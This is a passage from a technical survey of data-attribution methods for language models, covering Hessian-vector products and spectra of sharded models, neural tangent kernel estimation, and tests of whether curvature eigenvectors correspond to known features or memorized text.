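These results do not contradict Schioppa's, because Schioppa measured whether one layer reproduces the score from the whole network, while Ran and colleagues measured whether the output layer can be used to find text of the same kind as the query. The second is possible without reproducing the whole network's score. In their own data, RISE did almost equally well on the trigger task when it used a pretrained model that had not been trained on the candidates, so success on that task cannot show that the examples shaped the model's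 output.

The most practical test of RISE was selecting 5,000 texts from a pool of 50,000, 90% of which was junk, and training Pythia-1B on them. Of the texts RISE chose, 88% were good, compared with 65% for TrackStar, and the resulting model predicted good text much better. This supports using RISE to filter training data. For attribution, Schioppa's result is the more relevant warning, though it comes from small models. GPT-2 uses one matrix for both its token embeddings and its output layer, so the correlation of 0.16 may apply to the part of the network that RISE keeps and EOGP leaves out. Comparing output-layer scores with full-gradient scores on a large model would show how much information each method loses.

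The table summarizes the six methods. Their references differ so much that a smaller storage figure does not indicate a better method.

| Method | What it discards | Storage per example | Largest model | Reference for accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schioppa's sketches | All but $d$ random combinations of gradient entries | 8,192 to 131,072 numbers for a correlation above 0.99 | GPT-2 | Full-gradient inner products |
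| LoGra | Whatever lies outside a Kronecker projection | 0.5 MiB (70B model, in LoRIF's tests) | 8B (70B in LoRIF's tests) | Retraining of small models; inspection at 8B |
| FactGraSS | Most activations and output gradients, then detail lost in a sparse projection | 256 to 4,096 numbers per layer | 8B | Retraining of small models; one example at 8B |
| LoRIF | All but a low-rank part of each projected gradient; weak curvature directions | 0.09 to 0.37 MiB (70B model) | 70B | Retraining of GPT-2; tail-patch score at 7B and 70B |
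| RISE | Every layer except the output layer; curvature | 1 to 8 KB (32B model) | 32B | Labelled examples |
| EOGP | Embeddings and output layer; most directions; sizes of single coordinates | 15 to 460 KB (32B model) | 32B | Retraining of GPT-2; EK-FAC scores from 1B to 32B |

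## Measurements of curvature and kernels in large open models

EK-FAC, the reference for the largest comparisons in the previous section, assumes that there is no curvature between layers. Checking this on a large language model requires Hessian-vector products (HVPs) with the model's actual Hessian. Until 2025 nobody had published a full Hessian spectrum for a model above about 7 billion parameters, partly because the software that splits such models across many chips prevents the usual way of computing HVPs.

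### Hessian-vector products on a sharded model

At half precision, 120 billion parameters take 240 GB, more than most graphics processors (GPUs) can hold. Fully Sharded Data Parallelism (FSDP), a common training system, gives each GPU a slice of the parameters and assembles each layer only while the computation needs it. After the backward pass, it sums the gradients and sends each GPU the part for its slice. Granziol (2025), in *HessFormer*, explains that FSDP computes this sum outside the record that automatic differentiation keeps. The software therefore cannot differentiate the gradient, which rules out Pearlmutter's exact method.

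HessFormer computes the exact Hessian-vector product by placing whole layers on different GPUs instead of sharding them. This keeps the record of the computation intact, but the GPUs work one after another, so most are idle at any given time. On a machine with eight GPUs, one product for a 70-billion-parameter model took about three hours.

A February 2026 study of sharded models makes the opposite choice. It keeps FSDP and returns to finite differences, this time with a step in each direction:

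$$Hv \approx \frac{\nabla L(\theta + \varepsilon v) - \nabla L(\theta - \varepsilon v)}{2\varepsilon} .$$

Each GPU shifts its own shard by its part of $\varepsilon v$, the system computes an ordinary gradient, and both steps are repeated with the opposite shift. No GPU needs all of $v$. The Lanczos method also requires inner products, but each GPU contributes only one number to each of them. One HVP takes two gradients plus some arithmetic on each shard, so ten Lanczos steps take about as long as twenty gradients on the same data. In the study, running time improved almost in proportion to the number of machines. For models small enough to fit on every GPU, FSDP is slower than training without sharding. The study's estimate for a typical deep transformer is 135 milliseconds per training step with FSDP and 100 without sharding.

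### Step size and precision

The two-sided difference cancels the first error term in Pearlmutter's expansion. What remains is roughly

$$\frac{\varepsilon^2}{6}\,T + \frac{u}{\varepsilon}\,\lVert \nabla L \rVert ,$$

where $T$ measures how fast the curvature changes along $v$ and $u$ is the relative rounding error of the arithmetic. If $T$ and the gradient both have size 1, the best step in 32-bit arithmetic is about 0.006, with an error of 0.00002. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps only about two decimal digits, the best step is about 0.2 and the error 0.03.

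Real models have different constants, so the study tested a range of step sizes on Pythia-160M, a small open language model. The spectrum had isolated large eigenvalues for step sizes between 0.0001 and 0.001. At 0.00001 and at 0.01 they disappeared, and the spectrum looked like that of a random matrix. The same range gave consistent results on Pythia-1.4B. Storing the Lanczos vectors in bfloat16 halved their memory use and changed the results little, as long as the inner products stayed in 32 bits.

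The error formula leaves out the rounding that occurs when the computer forms $\theta + \varepsilon v$. *Antidistillation Sampling* (2025), which tested finite differences in bfloat16 on GPT-2 Large, found that this rounding erases steps that are too small, and that the best step size depends heavily on the size of the model. Model size matters because a random vector of length 1 with $D$ entries has entries of about $1/\sqrt{D}$. For 1.4 billion parameters and a step of 0.001, each weight should move by about $3 \times 10^{-8}$. Near 0.02, neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are $10^{-4}$ apart, so a weight of that size would not move at all. Neighbouring 32-bit numbers are $2 \times 10^{-9}$ apart, which is close enough to register the change. *Commutator Memory* (2026) therefore computes HVPs in 32 bits, and forms perturbed parameters in 32 bits even for models stored in bfloat16.

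For the 120-billion-parameter model, the study used a step of 0.0001. If it applied that step to vectors of length 1, as its formulas indicate, a typical weight should have moved by $3 \times 10^{-10}$. That is less than a sixth of the spacing between 32-bit numbers near 0.02, so most weights of that size would have rounded back to their original values, and the measured curvature would have come mainly from smaller weights. This is an inference from the published settings; the study does not report it. Later Lanczos vectors may be concentrated on fewer weights, which would reduce the problem. Repeating the run with a step ten or a hundred times larger would show whether rounding affected the measurement.

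### Spectra at 70 and 120 billion parameters

Granziol ran ten Lanczos steps on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of its larger R1 model. On Wikipedia text, the ten estimated eigenvalues ranged from −82,222 to 21,408. Multiplying each estimate's weight by the number of parameters gives a rough count of the eigenvalues it represents. By this count, −82,222 represents one or two eigenvalues, the nine estimates away from zero together represent about 50, and the remaining estimate, 0.0145, represents the rest of the 70 billion.

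That last number means little. On news text the corresponding estimate was 0.000001, and Granziol expects that another random probe on the Wikipedia text would also have given a value much closer to zero. Arithmetic in 32 bits has a relative precision of about $10^{-7}$, which for an eigenvalue of 82,000 is an absolute error of about 0.01. This is too imprecise to determine whether most directions are exactly flat or only nearly so. The difference matters a great deal for the trace, because 70 billion eigenvalues of 0.0145 add up to a billion, while the same number of eigenvalues of 0.000001 add up to about 80,000.

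Neither project reorthogonalized the Lanczos vectors for its largest model, because doing so requires storing them all. In a test on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, Granziol found several false duplicate eigenvalues within 25 steps and decided to use fewer than 20, often 10. Even ten steps may produce duplicates. On news text, the 70-billion-parameter model had eigenvalue estimates of −72,160 and −71,472, and the weight of the second corresponds to less than a ten-thousandth of one eigenvalue.

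Miani, Beretta and Hauberg, in *Sketched Lanczos uncertainty score*, partly solve this problem by compressing each Lanczos vector with a random projection as soon as it appears and making the compressed vectors perpendicular at the end. They prove that this gives nearly the same result as making the vectors perpendicular first and then compressing them. For a 120-billion-parameter model, 100 vectors take up 24 TB at half precision, while 100 sketches of 100,000 entries each take up 20 MB. The sketches are enough to measure how much of a gradient lies in the leading directions, but they do not prevent duplicates during the run.

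The largest model in the sharding study was OpenAI's 120-billion-parameter open-weight model. The study again used ten Lanczos steps without reorthogonalization, on Wikipedia text cut into 64-token sequences. It produced the first spectral density plot at this scale, but ten steps give only a very coarse estimate. The theoretical bound on the density's average error after $k$ steps is $18/(k-1)$, which equals 2 for $k = 10$. The whole rescaled spectrum is only 2 wide, so the bound gives no guarantee of accuracy.

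The extreme Lanczos estimates are more reliable than the estimated shape of the spectrum. In exact arithmetic, every Lanczos estimate lies between the smallest and largest eigenvalues, so a large negative estimate proves that some eigenvalue is at least as negative. Both the 70-billion and the 120-billion-parameter models had large negative estimates. The sharding study suggests that the OpenAI model has not memorized the text and speculates about a link to hallucination, but it calls the plot only indicative because OpenAI has not disclosed the training data.

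Granziol's results are mixed on whether the negative eigenvalues depend on the data. For Pythia-12B, they disappeared on a larger sample of the model's own training data but remained on Wikipedia text. The DeepSeek model had them on every dataset tried. Another possible explanation is that the Hessian's second term grows with the prediction error and can have either sign. A model given at most 63 preceding tokens makes larger errors than one with a full context, so short sequences may exaggerate the effect. Sample size seems to matter less, at least for small models, since using thirty times as much training text barely changed the spectrum of Pythia-160M.

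Some uses do not need a spectrum. *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics* (2026) introduces "critical sharpness", a stand-in for the largest eigenvalue that takes fewer than ten forward passes to compute once the direction of the next training update is known. Its experiments cover the training of OLMo-2 models with up to 7 billion parameters.

### How much curvature links different layers

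The sharding study also tested whether the Hessian is block-diagonal, with one block per transformer layer. For layer $b$, the full product splits into two parts:

$$(Hv)_b = H_{bb}\,v_b + \sum_{c \neq b} H_{bc}\,v_c .$$

The first part uses only the layer's own block of the Hessian, and the second comes from the blocks that link it to other layers. The study drew a random $v$ and computed the full product, then set $v$ to zero outside layer $b$ and computed the first part alone. If the Hessian were block-diagonal, the two results would be identical for layer $b$.

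| Average over layers ± spread | Qwen-0.6B, Wikipedia text | DeepSeek coder 1.3B, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the difference | 0.082 ± 0.054 | 0.0044 ± 0.0044 |
| Difference relative to the full product | 0.94 ± 0.06 | 1.21 ± 0.15 |
| Cosine between the two products | 0.31 ± 0.12 | 0.004 ± 0.127 |

The two Qwen ratios are one measurement. The entries of a random probe are uncorrelated, so the two parts of the product are perpendicular on average. By Pythagoras, the squared relative error and the squared cosine should add up to 1. With the spread across layers included, the mean squares are 0.889 and 0.111, which add up to 1.00.

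The squared cosine gives the share of the Hessian's squared entries that lie in the diagonal blocks, about 11%. This is because the expected squared length of $H_{bb}v_b$ is proportional to the sum of the squared entries of $H_{bb}$, and that of the full product to the sum over all the layer's rows. The share is similar in the first row of the two-weight Hessian from the opening section, $(1, -3)$, where the diagonal entry contributes 10% of the sum of squares. If squared entries were spread evenly over 28 equal layers, the diagonal blocks would hold 3.6%. Curvature in Qwen-0.6B is therefore about three times as concentrated within layers as it would be under an even spread, but most of it still links different layers.

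The DeepSeek result does not fit this relation, since its squares add up to 1.5. The study interprets the result as strong coupling between layers, but coupling alone would bring the relative error close to 1, not above it. Let $\rho$ be the length of the single-layer product divided by the length of the full one. For any two vectors,

$$(\text{relative error})^2 = 1 + \rho^2 - 2\rho \cos .$$

An error of 1.21 and a cosine near zero give a $\rho$ of about 0.7. With exact products and random probes, the cosine should also be about 0.7. A few dominant eigenvectors could distort the averages, but they would push individual cosines towards 1 or −1, producing a much wider spread than the reported 0.127.

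Numerical noise is a better explanation. Two products that are mostly independent noise are nearly perpendicular, and their relative error can reach 1.41. The DeepSeek model's full products were also about 1/24 as long as Qwen's, so the same amount of noise would have distorted them far more. This explanation is an inference from the published averages, and differences between the data batches used for the two products could have had the same effect. Computing the same product twice with different step sizes would be a simple check. Until someone does this, the Qwen figure is the better evidence, though noise in only the full product would look like cross-layer curvature there too.

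*Towards Quantifying the Hessian Structure of Neural Networks* (Dong, Zhang et al., 2025) proves that the Hessian approaches a block-diagonal form as the number of output classes grows. Language models have tens of thousands of classes, one per token. However, the proof covers only linear models and networks with one hidden layer, before training, so it does not cover the Hessian blocks that link different layers of a deep, trained transformer.

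Yusupov, Cherniuk and Frolov (2026), in *Scalable Kronecker-Fisher Approximation*, looked for practical effects of links between layers in four language models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters. They approximated the empirical Fisher matrix, including its cross-layer parts, by a sum of Kronecker products with a corrected diagonal. Then they rounded the weights of pairs of layer types to 4 bits. For some pairs, rounding both types together did more damage than the sum of rounding each alone, and these tended to be the pairs with large cross-layer entries.

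For small changes $p$ and $q$ to two layers, this excess in the loss is $p^\top H_{pq}\,q$, the part that a block-diagonal matrix omits. But Yusupov and colleagues measured perplexity, the exponential of the loss, which can show an excess even when the changes do not interact. For example, if perplexity starts at 10, each change alone raises it to 15, and the effects on the loss add, then both changes together raise it to 22.5. Adding the two separate increases in perplexity would give only 20. Their Hessian approximation is also rough. On a network with 8,000 parameters, where they could compute the true Hessian, it explained 42% of the squared entries.

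### From Hessian error to influence error

Standard practice in computing influence functions is to replace the Hessian with the damped Gauss-Newton matrix, as *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) notes. This is one reason a relative error of 0.94 on the Hessian does not mean that EK-FAC influence scores are 94% wrong. The raw Hessian is hard to use. When *Cross-Modal Latent Influence* (2026) tried conjugate gradients on it, the solver repeatedly hit negative curvature and stopped early, and the influence scores were unstable.

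The curvature that this replacement discards may lie mostly between layers. In the two-weight network, the Hessian has rows $(1, -3)$ and $(-3, 4)$ and the Gauss-Newton matrix has rows $(1, 2)$ and $(2, 4)$, so they differ only in the entries that link the two weights. *Better Hessians Matter* (Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues, 2025) points out that in networks with piecewise-linear activations, the two matrices likewise differ only in the blocks that link different layers. Transformers are not of this type, but a test on the true Hessian may still count as error some curvature that researchers deliberately leave out when computing influence scores.

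The inverse is the second difference. Random probes mostly register large entries, whereas a damped inverse gives the most weight to flat directions. Take two layers with one weight each and the curvature matrix

$$G = \begin{pmatrix} 100 & 5 \\ 5 & 0.3 \end{pmatrix} .$$

The cross-layer entries account for only 0.5% of the sum of squared entries. But with damping of 0.1, the true inverse gives the second weight a factor of 6.7, while the block-diagonal inverse gives it 2.5, so a small error in the matrix becomes a large one in the inverse. A large error in the matrix can also have little effect on an influence score, because the score uses particular gradients, which may avoid the directions where the approximation is bad. EK-FAC makes further errors within each layer, which the block test does not measure.

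Hong and colleagues measured the effect of each simplification in small perceptrons trained to recognize digits, with about 5,000 retrained models per setting. To measure curvature error, they applied each approximate inverse to training gradients, multiplied the results by the true Hessian and measured how far the products were from the original gradients. The table shows how much each step from the exact Hessian to K-FAC contributed to the total error and to the total drop in LDS for eight-layer networks.

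| Simplification | Share of error, 10 epochs | Share of LDS loss, 10 epochs | Share of error, 1,000 epochs | Share of LDS loss, 1,000 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hessian to Gauss-Newton | 3.5% | 72% | 0.04% | 5% |
| Dropping links between layers | 7% | 13% | 8% | 47% |
| Exact blocks to EK-FAC | 30% | −2% (a gain) | 51% | 9% |
| EK-FAC to K-FAC | 60% | 18% | 41% | 39% |

The size of an error in the curvature does not reliably predict how much it lowers LDS. After long training, dropping the links between layers accounted for a twelfth of the error but almost half of the loss in LDS, while EK-FAC's simplifications within layers accounted for half of the error and lowered LDS only a little. More accurate curvature still gave better scores overall, so the links are worth keeping where feasible. However, the networks were only 16 units wide, and Hong and colleagues cut off small eigenvalues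 instead of using damping, so the shares could be quite different in a language model.

Evidence from training is more favourable to layerwise methods. In *The Potential of Second-Order Optimization for LLMs*, Abreu, Kakade and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 150 million parameters using updates based on the inverse Gauss-Newton matrix. Training reached a target loss in 54 steps with the full matrix, 78 with a version that ignored all links between layers, and 292 with SOAP, a strong optimizer that approximates the curvature within each layer. Most of the benefit of curvature therefore remained without the links. This is weaker evidence for influence scores, which are computed once, because an optimizer can correct a poor step at the next one.

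### Kernel measurements without the kernel

The eNTK poses the same problem of size. For a network with $n$ outputs in total over all inputs, the kernel $K = JJ^\top$ has $n^2$ entries, but one vector-Jacobian product followed by one Jacobian-vector product gives $Kv$. Hazelden (2025), in *Fast Neural Tangent Kernel Alignment, Norm and Effective Rank via Trace Estimation*, uses such products to estimate four summaries of the kernel. Besides the trace, they are

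$$\lVert K \rVert_F^2 = \operatorname{tr}(K^2), \qquad r = \frac{(\operatorname{tr} K)^2}{\operatorname{tr}(K^2)}, \qquad \frac{\operatorname{tr}(K_1 K_2)}{\lVert K_1 \rVert_F\, \lVert K_2 \rVert_F} .$$

The second formula defines an effective rank, which equals $n$ if all the eigenvalues are equal and 1 if only one is nonzero. Unlike the effective dimension, it involves no damping. For eigenvalues of 100, 10, 1 and 0.1, the effective rank is 1.2 and the effective dimension at damping 1 is 2.5. The third formula measures the alignment of two kernels. Comparing a network's kernels before and after training shows how much its sensitivities have changed.

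Estimating the kernel's trace takes only one reverse-mode pass per probe, because $v^\top JJ^\top v = \lVert J^\top v \rVert^2$. Since $JJ^\top$ and $J^\top J$ have the same trace, forward mode alone also works, with probes $p$ in parameter space and the estimate $\lVert Jp \rVert^2$. Hazelden calls these estimators one-sided. They use one fewer pass per probe but cannot find the kernel's large eigenvalues the way Hutch++ does, so their error falls more slowly than that of Hutch++.

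The fastest method depended on the required accuracy and the shape of $J$. In a 15-layer perceptron with 3,200 outputs and 64,704 parameters, the reverse-mode estimator was best below about 100 samples. Hutch++ was best for high accuracy, reaching a relative error below one in a million in 0.06 seconds, while the exact trace took 1.96 seconds. The second test used a recurrent network with 48,000 hidden-state values and only 14,592 parameters. The exact trace took 26 minutes, but forward mode came within 1% of it in less than 0.1 seconds. The one-sided methods beat Hutch++ unless the required error was below about 0.2%.

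For the other three summaries, Hazelden used only Hutch++, since one-sided versions were generally slower. On a perceptron trained on handwritten digits, with $n = 5{,}120$, Hutch++ used 60 samples to estimate each summary to within 1%, in about a hundredth of the time an exact calculation took. Reducing the error to 0.01% took 7.5% of the exact calculation's time for the norm and the alignment, and about 25% for the effective rank. Hazelden ran all of these networks on a desktop processor. The algorithms can also be applied to language models, but the number of samples needed depends on how quickly the kernel's eigenvalues fall, and these tests don't show how quickly they fall in language models.

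Summaries are not enough for researchers who want the kernel's predictions or its eigenvectors, which may correspond to features. Mahowald, Bell and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Analysis of the Distilled Neural Tangent Kernel*, calculate that the full kernel of ResNet-50 on 1.3 million photographs would have 1.7 trillion entries. They reduce the problem in three stages:

1. Replace the training set with a much smaller set of synthetic images, whose internal activations match those of the real ones.
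2. Shorten the gradients on these images with a random projection.
3. Combine the projected gradients into a few synthetic ones that point along the kernel's leading directions, both within clusters of similar images and between clusters.

The first stage is a Nyström approximation that uses the synthetic images instead of random test vectors. The between-cluster directions in the last stage matter because the within-cluster directions missed roughly 14% of the kernel's variance.

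Mahowald and colleagues tested the method on ResNet-18 and a set of photographs in ten classes. They compressed the gradients of 500 synthetic images to five. A kernel model built from those five classified 76% of test images correctly and agreed with the network on 78%. They reported a total saving in computation and storage of up to a factor of 100,000.

The kernel for each class needed only 31 to 41 eigenvectors to capture 95% of its variance. But this was measured on the 500 synthetic images, which the first stage had already chosen to be compact, and the kernel on real photographs could have a longer tail of weak directions. Accuracy on ten classes is also weak evidence about individual eigenvectors, since many different kernels can produce the same classifications. The experiment supports using distilled kernels as low-compute substitutes for a network's predictions, but interpreting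 their eigenvectors would first require comparing them with those of the full kernel.

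## Tests on networks whose features are known

An accurately computed eigenvector may not correspond to a feature, a property of the input that the network detects and uses. The most direct way to check whether it does is to examine networks whose features researchers already know.

### Kernel eigenvectors in modular addition

Lin (2025), in *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK*, tested the eNTK on a small network that adds two whole numbers $a$ and $b$ and keeps the remainder after division by 29. The network has 512 hidden units and was trained on 70% of the 841 possible pairs. Earlier research had found that such networks represent each number by waves (for $a$, $\cos(2\pi k a/29)$ and $\sin(2\pi k a/29)$, with frequencies $k$ from 1 to 14) and combine these into waves in $a+b$. They also show grokking, which means they fit the training pairs first and only later, quite suddenly,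 begin to answer unseen pairs correctly.

A kernel eigenvector has one entry per input pair, so Lin could compare each entry with the value of a wave on that pair. The score was the squared length of the eigenvector's projection onto the sine and cosine of one frequency, which is 1 for a perfect match.

The trained network's kernel had two groups of 56 large eigenvalues, each followed by a sharp drop. There are also 56 waves in $a$ and $b$ (a sine and a cosine at each of 14 frequencies, for each of the two numbers). The eigenvectors in the first group did not match single waves, so Lin rotated them within the group, choosing the combinations that change most slowly from one number to the next. The rotated vectors matched the waves cleanly. Using the same procedure, Lin found that the second group consists approximately of waves in $a+b$ and $a-b$.

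The first group was present before training started. The second group's eigenvalues jumped at about epoch 90, when the network grokked. Its eigenvectors had begun to align with the waves well before that and kept aligning afterwards.

A short calculation explains the first group. In a wide untrained network, the first layer's part of the kernel is on average proportional to the square of the number of entries that two input pairs share. That square is 4 for identical pairs, 1 for pairs with the same $a$ or the same $b$, and 0 otherwise. The resulting matrix has one eigenvalue of 60, 56 eigenvalues of 31 and 784 eigenvalues of 2. The 56 eigenvectors span every function of $a$ alone or $b$ alone that averages to zero. Waves are one basis for this space, but functions such as "$a$ is 7", shifted to average zero, also span it. The smoothness criterion picked out the waves, and Lin notes that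 it had to be imposed by hand.

The first group therefore reflects the format of the data and is weak evidence of what the network learned. The second group is better evidence because it depends on training. But 56 dimensions are again enough for all functions of $a+b$ and $a-b$, so we can conclude only that the network computes something from the sum, not that it uses waves.

### A transformer and a small language model

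The first version of Lin's study, from October 2025, covered only this network and a toy autoencoder. The May 2026 revision added a one-layer transformer trained on modular addition. This test is stricter because each transformer relies on only a few frequencies, so the leading eigenvectors have to single out the waves at those frequencies from all the others.

The table shows four training runs from the robustness checks. Each score is the sum of the squared overlaps between a layer's leading eigenvectors and the waves at the frequencies that run used.

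| Accuracy on unseen pairs | Frequencies used | Attention layer, waves in $a$ or $b$ | Output layer, waves in $a+b$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2 | 3.73 of 4 | 3.94 of 4 |
| 96.9% | 4 | 6.65 of 8 | 6.41 of 8 |
| 91.9% | 3 | 4.65 of 6 | 4.26 of 6 |
| 67.0% | 4 | 5.03 of 8 | 4.36 of 8 |

Control features never scored above 0.30. The match was closest in the run that generalized best and weakest in the run that generalized worst.

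The output-layer column is not evidence for gradients, though. As in K-FAC, a layer's gradient for one token is $a \otimes \delta$, where $a$ is now the incoming activation vector and $\delta$ the gradient at the layer's output. The inner product of two such gradients is

$$(a^\top a')\,(\delta^\top \delta') .$$

For the output layer, the second factor does not depend on the input, so the kernel in Lin's formula contains only inner products of activations. Its eigenvectors are therefore those of an uncentered PCA of the activations. The same is true of the second matrix of the feed-forward layer, because no nonlinearity follows it in this transformer. In matrices before a nonlinearity, such as those of the attention layer, the second factor varies with the input, and comparing with PCA measures what the derivatives add.

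Lin made that comparison on Gemma-3-270M, a small language model from Google, using passages from children's stories. A kernel over every pair of passages and every possible next token would be far too large, so Lin used the final hidden layer instead of the logits and found the kernel's leading eigenvectors with the Lanczos method and Jacobian-vector products. The model has about 262,000 logits and 640 hidden values, so for 500 passages, using the hidden layer would reduce the kernel from 131 million rows to 320,000.

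The features were grammatical properties of the next word, such as being a noun or a past-tense verb. Lin scored each direction by its AUROC, the probability that a random passage with the feature ranks above a random one without it. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Over three repeat draws of the passages, the best kernel eigenvector beat the best PCA direction in 36 of 41 comparisons, by about 0.03 on average. For infinitives in the first draw, the eigenvector scored 0.98 and the PCA direction 0.89. One eigenvector's 20 highest-ranked passages all stop just before a verb in its base form, as in "The friendly bear decided to".

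This is a modest but fairly consistent advantage over a weak baseline. Most researchers now look for features with sparse dictionary methods, which learn a large set of directions, only a few of them active on any input. The scores are also correlations, so they do not show that the model uses these directions to choose the next word. Showing that would require changing the model along them.

### Hessian eigenvectors that separate two behaviours

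Two researchers made such changes in 2023, using a small convolutional network. Each training image was the average of a handwritten digit and a 6 × 6 black-and-white pattern with the same label, so the network could classify the image from either part. It learned to use both, correctly classifying about 95% of the mixed images and more than half of the images that showed only a digit or only a pattern. The researchers then trained it further on the separate digit and pattern images to get a cleaner signal.

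To remove one behaviour and keep the other, they computed the leading Hessian eigenvectors of the loss on each type of image. They moved the parameters by

$$\Delta\theta = t\,(I - V^\top V)\,v ,$$

where $v$ is a leading eigenvector for the behaviour to remove, the rows of $V$ are the leading eigenvectors for the behaviour to keep, and $t$ sets the size of the step. The subtraction takes out any movement that would damage the second behaviour. The loss rose steeply on one type of image and stayed low on the other, whichever behaviour they chose to remove.

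The method needs separate data for each behaviour. A two-parameter example shows why the mixed data are not enough. Suppose that behaviour A has curvature 1 along $(1, 0)$ and behaviour B has curvature 1 along $(0.6, 0.8)$. To remove B, the formula moves the parameters along $(0, 0.8)$, which leaves A unchanged. The Hessian for both behaviours together is

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 0.36 & 0.48 \\ 0.48 & 0.64 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1.36 & 0.48 \\ 0.48 & 0.64 \end{pmatrix} .$$

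Its eigenvectors are proportional to $(2, 1)$ and $(1, -2)$, with eigenvalues 1.6 and 0.4. A step along either eigenvector damages A and B equally. The true directions are not perpendicular, so perpendicular eigenvectors can only mix them.

The researchers ran into the same difficulty and could not sort the eigenvectors of the combined loss into two groups. Instead, they used a search that pushes the network away from its minimum until one behaviour breaks. This method worked on a modular addition network, but they considered it the part of their work least likely to extend to large models.

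### Memorized text lies in directions of low curvature

Researchers cannot list a large language model's features in advance, but they can identify passages it recites word for word. *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025) looks for the directions in weight space that carry such text in OLMo-2 7B, an open model with public training data.

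They computed K-FAC factors for the feed-forward layers from about 20 million tokens. If $u_i$ and $v_j$ are eigenvectors of the output-gradient and activation factors, with eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ and $\mu_j$, a weight matrix can be written as

$$W = \sum_{i,j} C_{ij}\, u_i v_j^\top, \qquad C_{ij} = u_i^\top W v_j ,$$

and K-FAC assigns the curvature $\lambda_i \mu_j$ to each component $u_i v_j^\top$. At layer 22, memorized text activated the flattest half of the directions 23% more strongly than other text did, while other text activated the steepest tenth 26% more strongly.

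This seems to contradict earlier research, which found that the loss on a memorized example is unusually sharp, but the curvature here is averaged over all passages. Suppose one passage in a million has a curvature of 100 along a direction that no other passage uses. The average curvature along that direction is 0.0001. A mechanism with a curvature of 1 on every passage has an average curvature of 1, which is ten thousand times as large.

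Merullo and colleagues then edited two matrices in each of layers 23 to 25. They kept the highest-curvature components that together made up 60% of the total curvature and set the rest to zero. The share of texts that the model recited exactly fell from 99.9% to 3.4% for memorized training passages and from 99.9% to 16.1% for famous historical quotations. After a competing method, which uses examples of memorized text to learn which weights to remove, the model still recited 6.0% of the passages and 60.0% of the quotations exactly.

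The edit did some general damage, raising perplexity on ordinary text from 19.0 to 22.8. Its effect on other tasks varied widely.

| Task | Accuracy after the edit, as a share of the original |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with the source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Questions answered from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics with much arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorized text | 3–16% |

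Accuracy fell most on rare facts. It dropped by 78% on the names of companies' chief executives but hardly changed on countries' largest cities. In one word problem, the edited model reproduced the original's reasoning exactly but then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. Merullo and colleagues leave open whether the model memorizes sums or calculates them with narrowly specialized directions.

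Curvature may not be essential to the result. An SVD edit, which removes small singular values of the weights and requires no gradients, left 3.0% of the passages and 17.5% of the quotations at a slightly lower perplexity. K-FAC had a clearer advantage in a 1-billion-parameter model, where it left 27.7% of the quotations, compared with 39.6% for the SVD edit. In an image model trained with 10% wrong labels, both edits cut the share of wrong labels that the model reproduced from 82% to 3.5%, but the model then gave the true label for 67% of the mislabeled images after the K-FAC edit and 59% after the SVD edit.

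These findings suggest that methods that keep only the top of the spectrum may work poorly for finding which document a model is reciting or where it learned an obscure fact, because both behaviours depend on flat directions. The Arnoldi method discards those directions, and EOGP's first step keeps only about the steepest 0.4% of directions in an average layer of the 32-billion-parameter model. Choosing the size of a random projection by the effective dimension has a similar effect. With damping of 0.01, the memorized passage's direction in the example above adds only 0.01 to the effective dimension, so a projection of that size may not represent it accurately.

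How much this harms attribution is an open question. The gradient of a recited passage also has components along steep directions, and these may be enough to identify the source. Merullo and colleagues tested what the model could still do, but not which documents an influence score would retrieve. Comparing truncated and complete influence scores, with recited passages as queries, would measure the harm directly.

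### More features than dimensions

Eigenvectors of a symmetric matrix can always be chosen perpendicular to one another, and a space with $d$ dimensions has at most $d$ perpendicular directions. A network can represent more than $d$ features in that space if few are active at once, by using overlapping directions that cause a little interference. This is called superposition.

The standard small example has five features in a hidden layer with two dimensions, arranged like the points of a regular pentagon. Let $w_1, \dots, w_5$ be their unit vectors. If the features are equally common and rarely active together, the activation factor $A$ in K-FAC is roughly proportional to

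$$\sum_{i=1}^{5} w_i w_i^\top = \begin{pmatrix} 2.5 & 0 \\ 0 & 2.5 \end{pmatrix} .$$

The two eigenvalues are equal, so any two perpendicular directions are eigenvectors. No such pair can represent five features, and even an exact $A$ does not determine the five feature directions.

As with nearly equal singular values, this matters only to researchers who interpret the vectors individually. It doesn't affect influence scores, because a matrix has the same inverse whichever eigenvectors one chooses.

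The kernel can represent more features, since its eigenvectors have an entry for every input and output. In Lin's toy autoencoder, 50 features passed through a hidden layer of only 10 units, yet the kernel's eigenvalues still dropped sharply after the 50th. With the correction that the theory prescribes for the features' unequal importance in training, the leading eigenvectors matched mainly the important features. They matched nearly all the features one to one only after Lin weakened that correction. Kernel eigenvectors must also be perpendicular, so features that tend to occur together in the data, such as nouns and singular words, cannot each have an exact eigenvector.

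### Directions fitted to gradients

Sparse dictionary methods avoid the restriction by learning directions that need not be perpendicular. Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey (2025), in *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition*, apply this idea to gradients. Their method, L3D, works as follows:

1. For each input, pick another input at random and take its output as a reference.
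2. Compute the gradient $g$ of the difference between the two outputs with respect to the parameters.
3. Multiply $g$ by a learned matrix $V_{\text{in}}$ to get one coefficient per direction, and keep only the largest tenth of the coefficients in the batch.
4. Multiply the result by a second learned matrix $V_{\text{out}}$ to reconstruct the gradient.
5. Adjust both matrices to reduce the error $\lVert g - \hat g \rVert / \lVert g \rVert$, where $\hat g$ is the reconstruction.

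Each column of $V_{\text{out}}$ is a direction in parameter space, which L3D treats as a small subnetwork. To save memory, L3D restricts these directions to low-rank changes of each weight matrix. It can reconstruct each input's gradient from a different small set of directions, whereas an SVD of the same gradients would use the same small set for every input.

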